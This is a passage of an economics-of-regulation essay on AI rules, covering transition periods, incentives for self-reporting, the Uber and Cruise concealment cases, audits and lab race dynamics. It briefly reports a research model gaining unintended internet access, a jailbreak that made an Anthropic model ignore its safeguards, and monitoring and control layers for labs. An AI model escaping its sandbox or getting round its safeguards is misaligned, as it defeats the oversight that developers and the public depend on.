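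In a 1993 study of 44 private electricity companies between 1969 and 1983, Randy Nelson, Tom Tietenberg and Michael Donihue estimated that the stricter treatment of new plants had raised the average age of the companies' equipment by about three years, or roughly a quarter. But they found no statistically significant increase in emissions from this ageing.

John List, Daniel Millimet and Warren McHone found in 2004 that the permit process discouraged modifications to factories in New York State but had little effect on closures. The government began enforcing the permit rules more strictly in the late 1990s. James Bushnell and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that the power plants most at risk of losing their exemption then cut their investment, with little sign of a change in emissions.

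The evidence from power plants better supports the claim that owners left old equipment alone than the claim that pollution increased greatly. Frontier labs are unlikely to behave like those owners, because users leave for better models within months and it is hard to imagine a model earning money for forty years. A bank is under much less pressure to replace a credit-scoring system that works well enough.

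The Clean Air Act also discourages companies from rushing to build before new rules apply. Its emission standards cover any plant whose construction begins after the government proposes them, even if they have not yet taken effect, so a company cannot avoid a standard by starting to build once it reads the proposal. The AI Act's dates, by contrast, were public at least a year in advance.

### When the date moves

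Postponing a start date penalises companies that prepared for it. The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In May, negotiators agreed to delay them, and the change took effect six days before the deadline. A company that wanted to be ready in August had to do most of the work before it knew about the delay.

In the hiring example, a company that complied in August 2026 would have spent roughly €170,000 more, in present value, than a rival that waited until December 2027. If the rival releases its tool before the new cut-off, it saves the full €780,000. Preparation still has some value because cautious customers may prefer a tool with proper documentation. But a company that prepared before the technical standards existed may have to redo some of the work.

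Each delay makes the next date less believable. A company that sees an even chance of another postponement has less reason to start work now. If many companies reason this way, few will be ready when the date arrives, which becomes an argument for postponing again. The amending regulation directs the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time to avoid further delay. DLA Piper's *Innovation Law Insights* (2026) advised clients against pausing their compliance work because of the changes. That is sensible advice for a company selling products already covered by several laws, but a company that expects to qualify for the permanent exemption has less reason to follow it.

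### The case for phasing rules in

Without any transition, a company could have to withdraw a product overnight because of a rule written after the product was built. Hospitals and employers that relied on the product would suffer too. Some duties are impossible to meet immediately. A company can't certify a system against an unfinished standard, and a lab may no longer have full records of the data it used years ago. Regulators also need time, since an authority that receives every existing system on one day will probably examine none of them properly.

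These are reasons for extra time, but few of them support a permanent exemption. The general-purpose rules are better in this respect than the high-risk rules, because every old model has to comply by a known date. The length of the transition could also depend on Shavell's distinction between lasting and continuing precautions. California comes close to this by requiring incident reports for both old and new models. The AI Act gives older general-purpose models two extra years even for incident reporting, although a lab can start reporting incidents without changing the model.

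## Does disclosure protect a developer or expose it?

When a lab reports an incident, a regulator learns something it might never have found out otherwise. Some laws reward the lab for reporting, but the report may also start an investigation or give claimants the evidence they need. A lab that expects this has a reason not to report.

### Making it cheaper to own up

Kaplow and Shavell's *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) shows how a regulator can induce firms to report their own violations. Suppose the penalty is 100 and the regulator catches 30 per cent of violators. A violator that stays silent expects to pay 30. If the regulator charges 29 to violators that report themselves, a violator expects to save 1 by reporting, so it reports.

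Self-reporting hardly changes deterrence, because a violation costs 29 instead of an average of 30. Its benefit is that the regulator has to inspect fewer firms. Suppose 400 of 1,000 firms gain enough from the violation to commit it. Without self-reporting, the regulator has to inspect 300 firms to keep the chance of detection at 0.3. With self-reporting, the 400 violators report themselves and the regulator inspects 30 per cent of the other 600, or 180 firms. It can't stop inspecting altogether, because the violators report only for fear of an inspection.

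Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly cleared a third of the violators they examined, a firm that stayed silent would expect to pay only 20, and the reduced penalty would have to fall to 20 as well. Kaplow and Shavell show that such mistakes nevertheless strengthen the case for self-reporting, because the regulator needs more inspections to deter firms equally well and so saves more when violators come forward.

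In practice many firms don't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount is often too small, that some firms underestimate the risk of a penalty, and that others know nobody is likely to catch them. A firm may also not realise it has broken the law, for instance because it doesn't know that a chemical it uses is listed as toxic.

The result is weaker for AI developers, who usually know what they did but not whether the law forbids it. Suppose a lab sees an even chance that a court would find its use of training data unlawful. Staying silent then costs it 15 on average, so it won't pay 29 to settle. The regulator could lower the charge to 14, but firms that knew they had broken the law would also pay 14, which would cut the deterrent by about half.

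The regulator could instead ask only for the facts and charge 29 if it later decided the conduct was unlawful. Reporting would then cost the lab 14.5 on average, slightly less than staying silent would. But the regulator would have to answer a hard legal question for every lab that came forward, which could use up the effort that self-reporting was meant to save.

Reporting to the regulator may also alert people who can sue. Suppose authors would win 40 from the lab if they discovered the copying and a court found it unlawful. A silent lab has a 0.3 chance of discovery and then a 0.5 chance of owing 140 (the full fine of 100 plus the authors' 40), so silence costs 21 on average. If the lab reports and the authors hear of it, the lab has a 0.5 chance of owing 69 (a reduced fine of 29 plus the authors' 40), which costs 34.5 on average. Reporting would then cost less than silence only if the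 regulator cut its fine from 100 to below 2. If the authors' claim were above about 43, even a full waiver of the fine wouldn't be enough.

### What concealment cost Uber and Cruise

In November 2016 two hackers told Uber they had copied its data, which included names and contact details for about 57 million passengers and drivers, and some 600,000 American driving licence numbers. The law was fairly clear, since almost every US state required companies to notify people after such a breach. Uber instead paid the hackers $100,000 through a scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and the company's security chief, Joe Sullivan, had testified to it ten days before the hackers made contact.

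Uber concealed a 2016 data breach until a new chief executive disclosed it a year later. In 2018 the company paid $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia. Its FTC settlement over an earlier breach had carried no fine, so prompt disclosure would probably have cost Uber far less. Prosecutors did not charge the company, partly because its new managers had come forward, but in 2022 a jury convicted Joe Sullivan, its former security chief, of obstructing the FTC and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation.

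Cruise, the self-driving car company owned by General Motors, had to report crashes to the US road safety regulator. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. The car failed to detect that she was underneath, tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Cruise employees described the crash to the regulator the next morning without mentioning the dragging. They tried to show a video, but the part with the dragging did not play. Cruise's written report also left it out. The company gave the regulator the video the same day, but did not correct the omission in a further report ten days after the crash.

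The regulator had the video, so the omission was almost certain to be discovered and makes little sense as a calculated gamble. Lawyers Cruise hired to review the episode blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. A model in which firms weigh penalties against the probability of being caught may not describe how employees behave the morning after an accident.

Cruise's fines were small, and losing its permits hurt the company much more. It paid $500,000 to resolve the criminal case, $1.5 million to the road safety regulator and, as Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported, $112,500 to California's utilities commission. The California DMV suspended the permits with immediate effect on 24 October 2023 (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*). It did so partly because Cruise had not disclosed the full details of the crash,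 according to KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco*. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, while its rival Waymo carried on in San Francisco.

Concealment was probably not the main reason General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024. The company blamed growing competition and the time and resources it would need, according to ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. Cruise had also lost more than $10 billion since 2016, according to WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis*. The state had suspended Cruise over safety as well as disclosure, so a candid report might not have prevented the suspension. But a company that admits a fault can win its permit back by fixing the fault, whereas Cruise also had to persuade officials to trust its reports.

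Prosecutors agreed to defer the criminal case against Cruise for three years, partly because the company investigated itself and shared what it found. Cruise offered to cooperate only after learning of the government's investigation. Kaplow and Shavell argue that the more evidence the authorities already have, the less a confession should reduce the penalty. If a company can get much of the benefit of cooperating after it has been caught, it has less reason to come forward before.

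The Uber and Cruise cases are poor evidence of how often concealment benefits a company, because successful concealment stays hidden. Even when a company is caught, the penalty can be small. OpenAI's failure to report the ChatGPT breach to the Italian authority accounted for only €320,000 of a fine that a court later annulled.

### Telling the regulator first

A developer can also tell a regulator about a plan before doing anything that might be unlawful. According to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), Meta did this in March 2024, when it told Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads on Meta for the EU, that it wanted to train its language model on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. From 22 May, Meta sent people in Europe more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to a form for objecting.

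On 14 June Meta announced that it would delay the training because the Irish authority, on behalf of its European counterparts, had asked it to. That month, the authority told Euronews (2024) that Meta had addressed a number of its enquiries. A company can therefore answer its lead regulator's questions and still have to stop when campaigners and other authorities object. In *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*, which Meta updated on 14 June, Fratta (2024) complained that the European authorities had known of the plan since March. He added that Google and OpenAI had already trained on Europeans' data.

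The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board for an opinion, which came in December 2024. Meta sent revised documents in February 2025 and planned to begin training on 27 May, eleven months late. By then it had made the objection form easier to use, given people more notice, added filters to the training data and the model's output, and rewritten its risk assessments.

These concessions gave Meta some protection. The authority did not fine it or open a formal inquiry into the training. On 23 May a court in Cologne refused a German consumer group's request to stop the plan. Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) claimed that the Board had affirmed that Meta's original approach was lawful, but the Board had only given general criteria for regulators to apply and had not ruled on Meta's plan.

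The protection was also provisional. According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the Commission "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of the data and may still act. It also required Meta to report on whether its safeguards work. In May 2025 it expected that report by October, but the annual report put the deadline after the end of a training run on European data.

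### What the delay cost Meta

Meta had told Europeans that without local information its assistant, Meta AI, could offer only "a second-rate experience", so it could not launch there. Facebook alone had 308 million daily users in Europe at the end of 2023 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). ChatGPT grew quickly during the pause. By OpenAI's count, average monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature rose from about 11 million in the six months to October 2024 to about 41 million in the six months to March 2025.

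The pause can't explain all of that growth, since ChatGPT also grew quickly in countries where Meta AI was available. Meta launched its assistant in the EU in March 2025, two months before it could train on European posts, so it was able to launch without that data. Meta may have exaggerated the damage to put pressure on regulators.

X is the closest comparison to Meta, because both used their users' posts under the same regulator. X started training Grok without waiting. After about four months it had to give up the posts for good, and it later faced a formal inquiry. Meta lost eleven months but kept the right to use the posts, at least for now. Meta fared worse than OpenAI, which trained on web data before approaching any European authority and kept its models.

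Early contact caused fewer problems for later companies. LinkedIn told the Irish authority in March 2025 that it wanted to start training AI on members' data in November. It agreed to use less data, filter out sensitive material such as trade union content and better protect under-18s, and the authority saw no need to intervene further. In February 2025, OpenAI told the authority about ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks such as booking a table. It gave officials a technical demonstration, improved its notices to users and launched the product in the EU in July, the same month as in the United States.

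Meta's delay probably spared other developers some delay of their own. Its plan raised the open question of whether companies may train on users' posts without asking for consent, and the Board had given an opinion by the time LinkedIn approached the authority. As with a test case in court, the first developer to ask has to wait for an answer that its rivals can also use.

### How much supervision changes

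Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026) announced in September that it had dealt with companies about roughly 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025. In May, deputy commissioner Cathal Ryan had said that AI accounted for a quarter of its contact with companies. Linkomies reports in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report* that generative AI made up 79 per cent of that activity. Technology companies started 43 per cent of their 352 contacts with the commission in 2025.

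The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) calls this voluntary supervision a "quasi-regulatory sandbox", although it doesn't limit a company to a small number of customers. Most of the contacts over AI ended in recommendations. The commission reports the biggest improvements in companies' legal basis for using data, what they tell people, how much data they use and how they protect children. It also advises developers to contact it early. A regulator has an interest in reporting that its advice works, and the count of 180 doesn't show how many products would have been harmful without that advice.

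There is better evidence that supervision can stop a plan altogether. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission revealed that several companies had planned to train on private messages their AI agents could read. After talks with the authority, they promised not to. People who write to someone with an AI agent may not know about the agent, so they would have had little chance to object. The authority did not name the companies, though Meta had said in March that it might train on messages that someone in a chat chose to share with its AI.

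The companies that discussed these plans lost something they wanted, and a company that had trained in secret might have kept it for years. But the authority also said publicly that training on private communications breaks the GDPR. That makes a later penalty easier to predict for every developer, including those that kept quiet. A developer that trains on such messages now can hardly argue that the law was unclear.

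### Promises that become duties

Frontier developers have less choice about what to disclose. California's SB 53 requires a safety framework and gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. New York's RAISE Act will allow only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A first violation of either law can cost up to $1 million.

These laws add a penalty for firms that don't report, whereas the self-reporting model offers a discount to those that do. The penalty is small. The laws' main duties apply to developers with revenue above $500 million, so $1 million is less than 0.2 per cent of their annual revenue. If a lab put the chance of discovery at 0.3, the penalty would add $300,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident, and a single lawsuit could easily cost more.

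Two other provisions of SB 53 may matter more. One protects employees who report dangers, which makes those dangers more likely to be discovered. The other exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so claimants can't simply ask the state for them. That makes reporting less risky for a developer, although a court could still order the company to hand over its own documents in a lawsuit.

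The Californian law also lets the state's attorney general seek a penalty from a developer that breaks its own framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had done so when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that under the framework this rating required safeguards to keep the model from acting against its developer's wishes. OpenAI replied that it had complied, because it read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work on its own for long periods.

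The dispute depended on the wording of a document that OpenAI had written. A developer that had promised less would have been legally safer, so the law may encourage labs to write vaguer frameworks. A lab can also change its framework, though it has to publish the new version and its reasons. Vague promises can still hurt a lab because customers and insurers read them too, but this probably influences labs less than their lawyers' wish to avoid a breach.

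### When a company's statements become evidence

*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI points to its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry.

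The states' theory depends on a gap between what a company told the public and what its product did. Reassuring the public creates that gap, and describing the risks accurately would narrow it. The suits therefore give developers more reason to avoid marketing a product as safe than to avoid publishing its faults.

Publishing faults has a different danger, because it can prove that the company knew about them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that was more than a million people a week. That number could help researchers and parents, but a claimant could also use it to argue that a later death was foreseeable. Showing that a company knew about a risk and did little is also one way to prove recklessness, which can bring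 punitive damages.

If a chatbot company never counts risky conversations, claimants have no figure to quote. This gives companies a reason not to measure the risk, which is worse than ordinary concealment because even the company doesn't learn of the risk. Courts can weaken this incentive by treating a failure to test as carelessness in itself. Compulsory testing and incident reports would do so more reliably, since every competitor would then have similar figures.

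### Letting outsiders in

A developer can also let outsiders find the faults. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

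In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. Its ability to ask for a delay deserves more suspicion than its ability to redact, because a report on a model that the company has already replaced will embarrass it much less.

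Anthropic compared METR's staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks. Those examiners work for an agency that can order a bank to change its conduct, and federal law lets a bank show them privileged documents without losing the right to withhold those documents from others. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and Anthropic has no comparable protection for what it shows METR. Anthropic therefore has a legal reason to limit what outsiders see, even if it is willing to hear bad news.

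### Safe harbours for audits

Some proposals would protect the people who look for faults. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to promise not to sue or ban researchers who test their products in good faith. Other proposals would protect developers that submit to audits. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, licensed and overseen by government, should certify developers that volunteer. Certification would shield those developers from liability when customers misuse their models.

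Ball's plan would give companies a strong reason to take part, but people harmed by the misuse could no longer recover damages from the developer. The plan also depends on honest certifiers, and a developer would prefer a lenient one. In a 2013 study, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied this problem at industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For about half of 473 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their work. These auditors reported far more honestly, and their plants cut pollution.

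American environmental law offers a narrower safe harbour. The Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of its fines for firms that find a violation through their own audit, report it within 21 days and fix it promptly. It can still collect whatever the firm gained from the violation, and it excludes violations that caused serious harm. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short found in 2011 that plants that used the policy went on to comply better, and that regulators inspected them less. Firms that volunteer may already be more careful, so the policy may explain only part of the better compliance.

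A waiver like this covers only the regulator's own penalty. For a lab that fears private lawsuits, American cartel law is a better model. The first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel can escape prosecution, and since 2004 it has also been able to limit what it owes the cartel's victims to their actual losses, instead of three times that amount.

In the earlier example, suppose the authors could recover only a third of their 40, or about 13, from a lab that had reported itself. The regulator would then only need to cut its fine to about 28, instead of 2, for the lab to come forward. The authors would lose nothing on average, because if the copying was unlawful they would receive 13 for certain, compared with a 0.3 chance of 40, worth 12, if the lab stayed silent.

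## Does frontier AI differ from the earlier cases?

A discount for reporting influences a lab only if the lab fears the penalty. Frontier labs may fear it less than Uber or Prosper did. They may gain more from being first, and the damages for the worst harm their models could do might exceed what they could pay. They also replace their models faster than courts decide cases. But the US government has begun to examine some of their models before release, and it can hurt a company much sooner than a court can.

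### What being first is worth

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled the race between labs in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 per cent, and the rest serves customers. Each lab tries to maximise

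e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

The first part is the chance that no catastrophe happens. H adds up the danger over the whole period, averaged across the labs because a catastrophe at one destroys the value of all three. The second part discounts the reward over the T months the lab needs to finish. In the brackets, Π is a commercial prize, p is the lab's chance of winning it, and B is what a surviving lab is worth even without the prize. A one-month lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a one-year lead by about 2.5.

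Going slower gives safety research more time. But if only one of the three labs slows down, H falls about a third as much as if all three did, and that lab bears the full loss from finishing later while improving its rivals' chances of winning the prize. Gan calculates how much a one-month delay must reduce H for a lab to accept it. Under a common rule that binds all three labs, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough. A racing lab needs about 0.083, or 33 times as much, and the contest for the prize accounts for 0.075 of that.

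| Scenario | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of three slows down, two respond | 0.06% and 35% | 69 months, and about 20 for the rivals | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
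| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one lab limits itself, risk falls by only 27 per cent as much as it would if the same limit bound all three. The rivals slow down a little, but they still finish about four years before the careful lab. A voluntary promise by all three wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

These numbers describe a scenario and are not a forecast. The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability, then set the value of a lead so that the model would reproduce this. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if labs race this fast, but not whether they will. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe, the common rule cuts it to 3.8 per cent. When the starting chance is below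 about 12 per cent, the model can't reproduce the race at all. The 69-month rule would nearly halt capability research, and no government has come close to requiring that.

The direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Uber had already behaved this way when it made its caution depend on whether regulators acted against a rival within 30 days. Frontier AI differs because one lab's disaster could also destroy its rivals, as a crash in a Lyft car did not destroy Uber. This gives frontier labs a shared reason to slow down that ride-hailing companies lacked, but a lab that slows down alone gets little of the benefit.

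### Could the companies pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks whether frontier AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that insurers cover for a single company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars in 2025. The start-ups would have found it harder, because they mostly owned software, a reputation and the skills of their staff, none of which creditors can easily sell. OpenAI had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. Investors might have given it the money to pay a $20 billion judgment, or they might have pulled out and forced it into bankruptcy.

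The start-ups have grown richer since then. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A $20 billion judgment would frighten its owners more now than in 2025, because they have more to lose and the company is more likely to survive to pay it. But a catastrophe could cost far more. The $1 trillion of damage in Weil's example would exceed the net assets of any company on Trout's list.

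Insurance doesn't currently fill the gap. Trout expects existing insurance to cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, such as a chatbot inventing a company policy. But standard policies exclude acts of war, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, which are among the catastrophes experts fear most.

Trout was surprised to conclude that inability to pay was a lesser problem than the race for market share. Trout thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not behave much differently if the law required their companies to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. A start-up that falls behind may lose its investors within a year, while a catastrophe is unlikely in any given year, so falling behind seems the more urgent threat to its survival.

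Competition does encourage some kinds of safety. A lab that stops its chatbot from making things up will win customers, but it gains much less from preventing a rare disaster that customers never see. As evidence that labs neglect such risks, Trout points to reports of rushed safety tests and to OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine learning researchers, 70 per cent wanted safety research to have higher priority. That supports the claim that labs do too little, but it can't show that competition is the cause. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, though the company did not fund the research.

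### Penalties for last year's models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he notes that AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies in four years.

Data protection cases have moved slowly. Italy took 23 months to fine OpenAI over the launch of ChatGPT, which is longer than the takeoff period in Gan's scenario. If a lab replaces its main model every six months, a ban after four months stops a model that is still on sale, but a fine after 23 months punishes the lab for a model three generations old. Amazon's case lasted almost eight years, long enough for about fifteen generations at that rate.

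The value of a lead changes the expected-penalty comparison even more than the lag does. Suppose three labs are level and one waits three months for legal advice. By the odds in Gan's model, its chance of winning the prize falls from 33 to about 29 per cent. If the prize is worth $100 billion, waiting costs the lab about $4.8 billion. If the lab has annual sales of $10 billion, the largest GDPR fine is $400 million, which has an expected cost of $99 million with the same 0.3 probability and two-year lag as before. At those odds, the fine would have to be about $19 billion to make the lab wait.

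A quick ban would deter the lab more than the fine, but perhaps not enough. Suppose the ban came four months after release and cost the lab $2 billion in profit. At the same odds, the lab's expected loss would be about $580 million, and it would not wait even if the ban were certain. If the prize were worth only $10 billion, waiting would cost about $480 million, so the threat of the ban would be enough to make the lab wait, but the threat of the fine still would not. Nobody knows the size of the prize, but a lab that believes it is very large has little reason to fear any penalty that leaves its place in the race unchanged.

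New models can also make a rule outdated. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets*, used about 80,000 simulated games in which 13 language models bargained, traded or tried to persuade one another. In their setup, two people each pick a model to act for them, and a regulator sets the rules, such as how many rounds of offers to allow, to make the result either as fair or as efficient as possible. They then added a new model and let everyone choose again. In more than 50,000 such comparisons, the regulator's old rules were no longer the best after 43 to 53 per cent of the releases.

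A release can change the rules even when nobody ends up using the new model. In one example, Alice receives 0.49 and Bob 0.50 before the release. Under the old rules, Alice would switch to the new model and make the outcome less fair, so the regulator changes the rules. Neither side then wants the new model, but Alice now gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46. Up to three in ten of the cases where one side gained and the other lost happened this way. The problem became more common when the regulator could ban one model, rising from 25 to about 41 per cent in bargaining games with a regulator that wanted fairness.

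In these simulations, releasing a model can change the law even if nobody uses it, whereas Uber needed millions of passengers to do so. But the simulated regulator knows every outcome in advance and changes the rules at once. Shapira and colleagues call their results controlled evidence, not a measurement of real markets. A real regulator would more likely leave the old rules in place for years. This delay is a problem for rules written in advance, and also for court decisions, which set the law based on the models that existed when somebody sued.

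### Government review before release

The US government has started to act before AI models are released instead of afterwards. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate new models before public release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that asked AI companies for early access. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the order set a 30-day period for voluntary review, down from 90 days in an earlier version.

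That summer, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*, OpenAI and Anthropic each got the government's go-ahead before widely releasing their newest models. The process was less voluntary than the order suggests. It involved licensing requirements, threats of export controls and talks with agencies that sometimes disagreed. Amazon had reported a way to trick an Anthropic model into ignoring its safeguards, and the government eventually imposed export controls on Anthropic. The government and the industry had never agreed how serious such a flaw must be to cause alarm. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that an agreed scale of severity might have prevented the controls.

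Like Italy's ban on ChatGPT, an export control can close a market within weeks, so a lab has to take it seriously even in a race. Altman called OpenAI's review "a very productive process" and said companies "really want to be confident" in their safety claims. But a lab can't predict the decision if nobody has settled what counts as serious. The reviewers are also short of money. The Center has $15 million a year, and the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that it would need $84 million to do what the administration's own AI plan asks of it.

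The review also does not protect a company that passes it. The White House denied that it had approved or disapproved OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5.6. A family that sued over harm from the model could point out that no official had certified it as safe. The companies therefore face something like a licensing system without the main advantage of a licence, which is knowing that they may go ahead.

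The government is also a customer. In 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Early in 2026 it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company refused to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. A government customer can punish a company as quickly as a regulator can, but here it punished the company for being too restrictive.

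On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and have a committee of independent directors oversee the results. The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump told reporters it was morally binding.

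The companies have until the end of December to set up the internal team and hire the auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that control standards and board reviews are due in January. Missing a date carries no penalty, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The accord could still have legal effects. Consumer protection law forbids companies from misleading the public, so a company that announced an audit and then ignored the results would give the states a case like the one they brought against OpenAI in October.

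Gan doubts that the accord will slow the race, because it doesn't limit speed. In the model, if audits led every lab to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety instead of 5, the labs would give up part of the safety gain to go faster, using 75 per cent for capability instead of 50. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. If a common rule also limited speed, it would fall to 4 per cent.

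### Who waited in Europe

The prospect of later judgment sometimes stops companies from deploying AI, and several have kept finished products out of Europe. Google opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU. It planned a European launch for June, but Ireland's data protection authority objected that Google had not given it enough information about privacy. Google added explanations and ways to object, promised a report after three months, and launched in July. The law clearly explains that delay of about a month.

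Apple announced in June 2024 that its AI features, called Apple Intelligence, would not reach the EU that year. It blamed "regulatory uncertainties" caused by the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to work with competitors' products. That October Apple released the features in the EU on Macs, whose operating system the Act did not cover, but not on iPhones, whose operating system it did. The difference suggests that the law contributed to the delay. European iPhones got the features in spring 2025, in the same update that added French, German and other languages, so many Europeans would have waited until then anyway. Apple also opposes the Act, so it had a reason to let customers blame the law.

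The image-and-text models that Meta withheld from the EU in 2024 were unavailable there for longer. Meta still planned to release them in Britain, whose data protection law is almost identical, and complained that EU authorities took longer to interpret theirs. The licences for its models of September 2024 and April 2025 both denied rights to people and companies based in the EU. OpenAI and Google sold models that handled images in the EU throughout, so the law did not rule out such products. Meta was then in its own dispute over training on Europeans' posts.

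These three companies are all large. Because the GDPR's maximum fine rises with a company's total revenue, Meta's advertising business exposed it to a fine of about $5.4 billion in 2024, over models it gave away. OpenAI risked less than a hundredth of that, so it had much less reason to wait. Fear of later penalties most strongly deters companies with large businesses outside AI, and their caution then puts them at a disadvantage against start-ups.

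### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped or postponed some training in 2026, though no law in their home country required it. In August, Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* reported that OpenAI had announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, when the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

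OpenAI says it paused training in September for safety reasons. The law may also have played a part, since a developer can be sued if its model breaks into somebody else's computer. California requires companies to report critical incidents, but not to stop training. Competition probably helps explain why the pause lasted only eleven days, which was long enough for OpenAI to fix a specific fault.

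Anthropic had no such fault to fix, and no incident had caused its delay. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks (StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to safety-related projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

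By the odds in Gan's model, a six-week delay would cut the chance of winning for one of three evenly matched labs from 33 to 31 per cent, a real but modest loss. The benefit may be even smaller. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

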